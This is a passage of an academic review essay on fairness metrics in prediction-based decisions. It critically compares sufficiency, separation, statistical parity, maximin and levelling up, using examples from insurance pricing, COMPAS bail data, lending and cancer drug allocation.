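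Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, add that Hedden offers no positive argument for calibration and by his own account supports it because it is "the only one left standing". Hedden also calls it intuitively compelling. Baumann and Loi point out that a metric can be necessary in one context without being necessary in all of them. This is the right way to limit Hedden's result, and it means that the case for a metric has to be made for each particular field.

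### Insurance premiums

Insurers traditionally regard a price difference as unfair only if it treats equal risks unequally. Loi and Christen (2021), in *Choosing how to discriminate*, argue that even accurate pricing can wrong people, and give four principles to explain why:

- People should not pay more because of traits they did not choose, such as their sex or their genes.
- They should not pay for other people's choices. If rowdy, hard-drinking fans buy football outfits, a sober man who just likes the look of the outfit should not pay more for life insurance.
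- They should not pay for morally worthy choices, such as giving up a well-paid career to care for a relative.
- People should not profit from statistics that their own injustice produced.

All but the third apply to an imaginary country where one ethnic group discriminates against another at work, and the victims die younger as a result. A life insurer there has no data on ethnicity, but its model links buying sunscreen to dying earlier. The victims buy more sunscreen, so they pay 30% more on average. In Britain, men kept paying more than women for car insurance after a European court ruling barred insurers from using sex to set prices, because insurers still used information such as the type of car and whether the owner had modified it.

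Statistical parity would remove this kind of indirect discrimination but would usually reduce accuracy. If premiums do not reflect risk, low-risk customers may leave, which raises prices for those who remain and drives out still more. Drivers also have less reason to be careful. Even an egalitarian may prefer accurate prices to a market that collapses. For example, if poor villagers live in an earthquake zone, expensive insurance makes them poorer than city dwellers, but an earthquake would make uninsured villagers poorer still.

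Loi and Christen therefore do not require any single metric. They suggest giving each moral principle a credence, scoring each algorithm by each principle, and adding up the scores weighted by credence. In their example, the most accurate algorithm scores −81. An algorithm with no indirect discrimination scores 0, but it is too inaccurate for the market to sustain and leaves everyone uninsured. A compromise has the highest score, 7. This result is fragile, because raising the credence in the principle about unjust statistics from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the compromise's score to −3 and makes the algorithm that leaves everyone uninsured the best option.

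Their second method doesn't use credences. An insurer may replace its most accurate algorithm if the new one increases total utility, helps the worst-off, reduces inequality and can survive in the market. People with different moral views could all accept such a change, but there may be no algorithm that meets all four conditions. The trade-off may also be smaller than the examples suggest. In the American Academy of Actuaries' *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, fairer models were only slightly less accurate and in some scenarios attracted more low-risk drivers.

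Baumann and Loi choose sufficiency as the metric for private insurance. They assume that customers have agreed to share only the costs of bad luck, and that low-risk people have no duty to subsidise high-risk people. Statistical parity conflicts with these assumptions when groups differ in average risk. Suppose one group has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, and another has one low-risk member and two high-risk members. If people with the same risk must pay the same premium, low or high, the groups' average premiums are equal only if 2 × low + high = low + 2 × high, so everyone must pay the same. An insurer that charged a single price would tend to lose its low-risk customers unless the state made them stay.

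Separation is a worse metric for insurance because it compares people whose claims turned out to be the same, while the point of insurance is that the price should not depend on who turns out to be unlucky. Baumann and Loi call it absurd to demand that drivers with no accident in nine years should have paid nothing.

They argue for sufficiency by comparing what customers get for their money. The benefit of insurance is the cover it provides, which they measure by expected claims. If men who pay $800 a year have twice the expected claims of women who pay the same, the insurer is like a baker who gives men twice as much bread as women for the same price. Sufficiency rules this out because it requires expected claims to be equal across groups among people who pay the same premium.

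This insurance case supports sufficiency much better than the racing example Loi and colleagues used for FEC. A customer acquires a claim to coverage by paying for it, so it makes sense to treat the premium as the justifier. In the racing example, the company's own recommendation reduced a client's claim to survival.

In their footnotes, however, Baumann and Loi connect their view to FEC in another way, treating risk as the justifier and the premium as the harm. This version requires people with the same risk to pay the same average premium in each group, which can conflict with sufficiency. Suppose that low-risk customers have expected claims of $400 and high-risk customers $1,200, and that 75% of women and 50% of men are low-risk. An insurer puts 80% of each risk type in the correct price band, regardless of sex. Women and men with equal risk then pay the same on average, but the women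 in the cheaper band have average expected claims of about $460 and the men in it about $560. Baumann and Loi prefer sufficiency partly because an insurer can test it, whereas nobody can observe an individual's true risk.

They tried such a test on data from 678,013 French motor liability policies, comparing owners of cars under ten years old with owners of older cars. A pricing model that ignored the car's age systematically disadvantaged owners of newer cars. Adding the car's age removed the gap and slightly improved the model's predictions. An insurer in the European Union could not close a gap between men and women this way, because it may not use sex to set premiums.

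The two insurance papers lead to different conclusions about the imaginary country. Its insurer could fully satisfy sufficiency while charging the victims of discrimination more, because they do die younger. Baumann and Loi avoid this result only by assuming that the difference in risk calls for no compensation. Their metric suits insurance markets where that assumption is true, but Loi and Christen's principles give reasons to doubt it in others.

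### A procedure for choosing

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, turn FEC into a procedure for data scientists. The data scientist first defines the benefit, the groups and the justifier, which together determine the metric, and then finds the most useful decision rule that satisfies it, fully or in part. The procedure also lets users declare some values of the justifier irrelevant. For example, a bank might decide that fairness concerns only applicants who would repay.

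| Benefit (U) | Justifier (J) | Relevant values of J | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, D | None | None | Statistical parity |
| Decision, D | Observable factors that justify a difference | All | Statistical parity among people with the same factors |
| True outcome, Y | Decision, D | Both | Sufficiency |
| Decision, D | True outcome, Y | Both | Separation |
| Decision, D | True outcome, Y | Y = 1 | Equal true positive rates |
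| Decision, D | True outcome, Y | Y = 0 | Equal false positive rates |

Being able to ignore some people makes the procedure more flexible, but it can also hide a moral problem. Baumann and Heitz note that a loan may harm a borrower who cannot repay it. In that case, the bank also has to consider how it distributes that harm.

They demonstrate the procedure on ProPublica's COMPAS data, using their own model to predict reoffending. Release is the benefit, and it is justified for defendants who would not reoffend. They hold that the main question of fairness is who bears the harm of needless detention, so they require equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Without this constraint, the most accurate rule detains everyone whose predicted risk is at least 50%. It classifies 66.8% of defendants correctly. Among those who would not have reoffended, it detains 35% of Black defendants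 and 21% of white defendants. Equalising these rates raises the threshold to 51% for Black defendants and lowers it to 44% for white defendants.

Accuracy drops only to 66.2%, and both groups' false positive rates become 30%. The share of harmless defendants who go to jail falls by 5 percentage points among Black defendants and rises by 9 among white defendants, which closes the 14-point gap.

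## Do fairness metrics measure distributive justice?

Baumann and Heitz's adjustment to the COMPAS data at least spared some Black defendants needless detention, but equality doesn't guarantee that anybody gains. A bank that approves 60% of creditworthy men and 50% of creditworthy women could equalise the rates by approving 40% of each. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Separation, sufficiency and statistical parity all permit it, because they require only that the groups' rates match.

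### The worst-off group

Heidari and colleagues offered an answer in the same paper where they mapped metrics onto equal opportunity. Some egalitarians, including Roemer, replace strict equality with maximin, which permits an inequality if it makes the worst-off group better off. Heidari and colleagues therefore proposed scoring a model by the average utility of the group with the lowest average. A developer sets a limit on error and then looks for the model with the highest score within that limit.

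The measure descends from Roemer's idea of comparing people who hold the same rank within their own group, but it keeps little of that idea. Applying maximin separately at every rank usually fails, because no single model is best for all ranks. Heidari and colleagues therefore average over the ranks before comparing groups, which gives each group's mean. Suppose that in one group the lower half by effort get 1 and the upper half get 5, while everyone in another group gets 3. At every level of effort, people in the two groups get different amounts, but both groups average 3, so they are equal on this measure. Heidari and colleagues point out that nobody has to specify what people merit to use the measure. That is convenient, but leaving out merit removes most of what made it a measure of equal opportunity, unless somebody builds merit into the utility function.

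Heidari and colleagues tested the maximin method on a public dataset, using a linear model to predict the violent crime rates of 1,994 US communities from 101 features, such as average family income and the number of police officers per head. The protected group was communities where most residents were African American, Hispanic or Asian. They compared the method with an earlier one that reduces the gaps between groups in how far predictions overshoot or undershoot. With the earlier method, both gaps quickly fell to zero, but the disadvantaged group's average utility was very low. With the maximin method, both the gaps and the disadvantaged group's utility grew as the limit on error loosened. Heidari and colleagues concluded that the wrong fairness measure can have "devastating" consequences for disadvantaged people.

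This is weak evidence. They invented the utility functions, as they say openly, and they judged their method on the very quantity it maximises, so it could hardly lose. The functions also have an odd consequence. Write Y for a community's actual safety, from 0 (the most violent crime) to 1 (the least), and S for its predicted safety. The utilities are

Mostly white communities: 1 + 0.5SY − 0.5S

Other communities: 1 + 3SY + 2S − Y

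If predictions are accurate (S = Y), utility is never above 1 in the mostly white communities and never below 1 in the others. At Y = 0.5, for example, it is 0.875 in the former and 2.25 in the latter. Heidari and colleagues count the group with the lower average as disadvantaged, so the disadvantaged group is the mostly white one unless the model greatly underestimates safety in the other communities. The comparison method raises predicted safety, which by these formulas helps the other communities and hurts the mostly white ones. The "devastating" result therefore probably describes mostly white neighbourhoods that an algorithm rated as too safe. The experiment illustrates that groups can have equal errors but unequal welfare, but it gives no reason to think that the usual metrics harm minorities in practice.

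### Four choices and a cancer drug

Baumann and colleagues added the pattern of justice, a rule for what makes a distribution just, to the choices of utility, groups and justifier. The patterns include equality, maximin, a minimum level of utility for every group, and prioritarianism, which sums the groups' utilities with extra weight on the worst-off group. In the simplest version, utility has four possible values, one for each combination of decision and true outcome.

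The standard metrics are the cases in which the pattern is equality. The derivations from FEC equated utility with either the decision or the true outcome alone. Letting utility depend on both reveals the assumptions behind a metric. A bank that equalises true positive rates between men and women assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who would repay it, that only those people have a claim that matters, and that equality is worth having even if it leaves both sexes worse off. Baumann and colleagues think there are good reasons to dispute all three assumptions. For instance, a loan might also benefit someone who cannot repay it, but the true positive rate excludes that person.

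Their main example is a new drug that cures a cancer but gives some patients side effects that spoil the following year. Measured in years of healthy life, utility is 0 for a patient cured without side effects, −0.4 for an untreated patient and −0.8 for a patient with side effects. If p is a patient's chance of avoiding side effects, the expected utility of treatment is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−0.8) = −0.8(1 − p)

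This exceeds −0.4 only if p is above 0.5. The hospital uses the same cut-off, but for reasons of cost. Because the clinical trials did not enrol a representative range of patients, minority patients are more likely to suffer side effects, and fewer of them get the drug. Someone choosing among the standard metrics might well pick statistical parity, since being prone to side effects doesn't make a person less deserving of a life without cancer.

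The hospital could equalise treatment rates only by treating minority patients below the cut-off, refusing majority patients above it, or both. A minority patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects expects −0.48 with the drug and −0.4 without it. A majority patient with a 60% chance expects −0.32 with the drug and −0.4 without it. Treating the first patient and refusing the second would leave each 0.08 worse off, so both groups would lose.

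Measuring consequences instead of decisions would not be enough to prevent this. The minority group is already as well off as the drug can make it, so the hospital could equalise average utility only by denying the drug to majority patients whom it would help. Maximin, which Baumann and colleagues prefer here, doesn't require that.

The example depends heavily on its numbers. If the harm from side effects were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the drug would be worth taking whenever p was above 0.2, and treating more minority patients would benefit them. So the example is a strong argument for finding out how a decision affects people before equalising its rate across groups, but it doesn't count against statistical parity in medicine generally.

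### Justice for individuals, fairness between groups

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* begins with a mismatch that the earlier papers had left unexplained. Theories of justice are mostly about individuals, whereas group metrics compare groups. Rawls is a partial exception, because he wrote about a "representative" worst-off person. But it isn't obvious why an egalitarian who thinks everyone should have the same should be satisfied when men and women have the same on average.

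Hertweck, Heitz and Loi answer that she shouldn't be. They think group metrics instead test whether departures from the ideal distribution fall more heavily on some groups than on others. No real decision system achieves that ideal, so some people always get less than they should. A decision-maker therefore needs to measure both how far individuals are from the ideal and how unfairly the departures are spread across groups. They call an unfair spread a "structural injustice".

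They show with two simple cases that neither measurement can replace the other. In a class where everyone deserves a B, a prejudiced teacher gives a C to every member of a small minority. Grades barely vary across the class, so the distribution is close to the ideal, but only the minority gets less than it deserves. In the other case, a bank clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin. Equally deserving applicants get very different results, but the clerk favours no group. FEC had already separated unjust results from unfair procedures in much the same way. The new step in 2024 was to apply the distinction to theories other than egalitarianism, where it changes the formulas.

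When justice requires everyone to have enough of some good, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold, rather than each group's average. Suppose everyone needs 10 units to survive. In group A, 95% of people have 10.1 units and 5% have none, so the average is 9.6. In group B, 95% have 9.9 units and 5% have 20, so the average is 10.4. A test that requires each group's average to reach 10 would pass group B, where only 5% of people have enough to survive, and fail group A, where 95% do.

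Averages also mislead under maximin, because a rule that maximises the average of the worst-off group ignores the worst-off people if they belong to a group that does well on average. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi say the measure from Heidari, Loi and colleagues has this flaw. They would look at the worst-off 5% of people instead.

| Theory of justice | Ideal for individuals | Naive version for groups | Test proposed in 2024 |
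|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | Everyone has the same utility | All groups have the same average | All groups have the same average |
| A minimum for all | Everyone is above the threshold | Every group's average is above the threshold | The same share of each group is above the threshold |
| Maximin | The worst-off person does as well as possible | The worst-off group's average is as high as possible | Members of each group are equally likely to be in the worst-off 5%, or the worst-off 5% of each group have the same average |

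The objection also applies to the framework of Baumann and colleagues. Their maximin and their minimum level both use group averages, so they match the naive versions exactly. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* doesn't cite that framework, although all three of its authors had worked on it. Baumann and colleagues concede that averages can hide differences within a group. They also describe their minimum as a level that everyone should reach "in expectation". This would be a fair defence if all members of a group faced the same odds, but Castro and Loi had argued that they don't, since an algorithm normally fixes each person's result. The framework can still accommodate the objection. If utility is 1 for people who reach the threshold and 0 for everyone else, its egalitarian pattern gives the test that Hertweck, Heitz and Loi recommend.

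The revision doesn't go far enough because they leave the test for egalitarianism unchanged, and that test compares group averages. A group whose members all get the same can have the same average as a group split between winners and losers. Every departure from equality then occurs within the divided group. By their own account of what group metrics are for, a metric ought to detect this, but comparing averages doesn't. They might reply that gains and losses within a group cancel out, but that reply treats equality as owed to groups rather than individuals.

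Moving from groups to individuals also creates a problem in the cancer example. Under the hospital's rule, some treated patients get side effects and end up with a utility of −0.8. If the hospital treated nobody, everyone would be at −0.4. Applying maximin to individuals would therefore mean withholding a drug that helps most of those who take it, and focusing on the worst-off 5% would usually lead to the same result. One solution is to use each patient's expected utility at the time of the decision instead of their actual outcome. No treated patient then has a utility below −0.4. This seems right for medicine, but it is a further moral choice, and Hertweck, Heitz and Loi don't discuss it.

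### Minimum levels instead of equality

A rule can do well on one of the two measurements and badly on the other. Suppose a cautious rule brings 70% of each group up to the threshold, while a generous rule brings up 80% of one group and 90% of the other. The generous rule is better for both groups, but only the cautious one treats them equally. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi regard the trade-off as a moral question and suggest, as one option, admitting only rules that are fair between groups and then choosing the most just of these. They compare this to the priority Rawls gave fair equality of opportunity over the interests of the worst-off. In this example, the option would select the cautious rule and so reintroduce levelling down, a risk they acknowledge their tests carry.

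Hertweck, Heitz and Loi take a possible remedy from Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, who proposed "levelling up" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). Levelling up means setting a minimum that a rate must reach in every group, instead of equalising the rate across groups. If the minimum is that 80% of each group should reach the threshold, the generous rule passes and the cautious one fails. Someone who objected to the departures because they were unequal will still object to the remaining gap of 10 percentage points, while someone who objected because they were large may be satisfied. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi think reasonable people can disagree about whether the gap is unjust.

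A minimum rate stops anyone from achieving fairness simply by making people worse off, but it doesn't help if the rate is a poor guide to benefit. Requiring the hospital to treat a minimum share of minority patients would harm the same patients as statistical parity did. Levelling up therefore requires an account of utility as much as equality does.

### Separating predictions from decisions

Kuppler and colleagues distinguish fairness from justice differently in *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), treating fairness as a property of the prediction and justice as a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions. A rule is just if it follows a well-supported principle of equality, desert, need or efficiency. In one example, an institution has two units of a good for three candidates, who would gain two, three and four points from receiving one. Efficiency gives the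 units to the two candidates who would gain most. Equality of outcomes gives them to the candidates who would gain two and four points, because of where each candidate starts. The quality of the predictions cannot determine which allocation is right.

On their definition, a prediction is fair if its errors have no systematic relation to any feature of the person, including unrecorded features and features the law doesn't protect, such as being left-handed. They argue that equality of opportunity governs the distribution of goods, not of errors, so it can't justify a metric that equalises errors.

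The argument has some force against Heidari and colleagues, who described a model's errors as the advantages it distributes. It is much weaker against FEC, which is about what people get from a decision. A false positive in a bail hearing matters because it sends a harmless person to jail, and liberty is certainly a good. Kuppler and colleagues also say that fairness and justice never conflict, but that is because they assign the two to different stages. A bad prediction causes harm only once someone acts on it, and that harm is then part of the distribution that a theory of justice has to assess.

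Kuppler and colleagues' definition of fairness is also extremely demanding. If all of a person's features together determine what she will do, they also determine the error in any prediction about her, and only a perfect predictor could then be fair. They accept that the standard may be unreachable and treat it as something to aim for. In practice, they suggest running a regression to see how much of the variation in errors the recorded features explain. This would be useful in an audit because it could reveal, for example, a bias against left-handed people that a comparison of races or sexes would miss.

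### What a single decision leaves out

All these proposals assess one decision system at a time. In *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) argue that this misrepresents equality of opportunity. They distinguish fair contests from fair life chances, using Bernard Williams's example of a society in which anyone may compete to become a warrior but only the children of warriors get the training needed to win. Even if each contest is fair, a child's prospects depend on her parents.

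Arif Khan and colleagues argue that Rawls's principle is about life chances, and that Heidari and colleagues were therefore wrong to equate it with separation or statistical parity. Suppose two college applicants rank equally high within their own groups, but one has had far fewer advantages. Roemer's version of equal opportunity requires the college to treat them alike, so it might admit both. Arif Khan and colleagues read Rawls as also requiring the college to offer the disadvantaged student tutoring and a scholarship, because she will otherwise have to work much harder to do equally well. Admission statistics would not show whether the college had done this.

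This reading of Rawls is convincing, but the derivation of separation still works, whatever one calls the principle behind it. The reading undermines only Heidari and colleagues' suggestion that an algorithm with equal error rates gives people the kind of opportunity that Rawls wanted.

Arif Khan and colleagues also interpret the impossibility result morally. They associate sufficiency with rewarding past performance, and equal error rates with estimating future performance fairly. They say the two conflict because people have had unequal life chances. This explanation requires treating base rates as a proxy for life chances, which is plausible in hiring but less so for a hereditary disease, where base rates can differ without anyone having been treated unjustly.

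Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, doubts that distribution is the right subject. Drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, she imagines Mandy, a badly paid single mother in a city where a technology company has driven up rents. When her landlord evicts her, Mandy applies for a loan from a bank that uses the company's algorithm. The algorithm satisfies a fairness metric, and she gets the largest loan available. The company boasts of having put social justice into practice. But rents stay high, and Mandy will probably go into debt.

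The framework of Baumann and colleagues can handle part of this objection, which is a problem of measurement. A loan that leaves Mandy worse off has negative utility, so a bank that measured consequences would not count it as a benefit. The rest of the objection stands, because the bank can only choose how to hand out loans, and Mandy's problem is the housing market. Kasirzadeh concludes that work on fairness should also consider who holds power over people in Mandy's position and who is responsible for changing it.

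Hertweck, Heitz and Loi strongly agree in a footnote, and they warn against treating a good score as proof of justice. They use "structural injustice" only for what a decision system's data can reveal. The term is a poor choice for that, because their own example is one prejudiced teacher, whereas Mandy can lose her home without anyone in her city being prejudiced. The cancer case has a similar limit. Minority patients do worse because of how researchers recruited for the trials, and no rule for allocating the drug can correct that.
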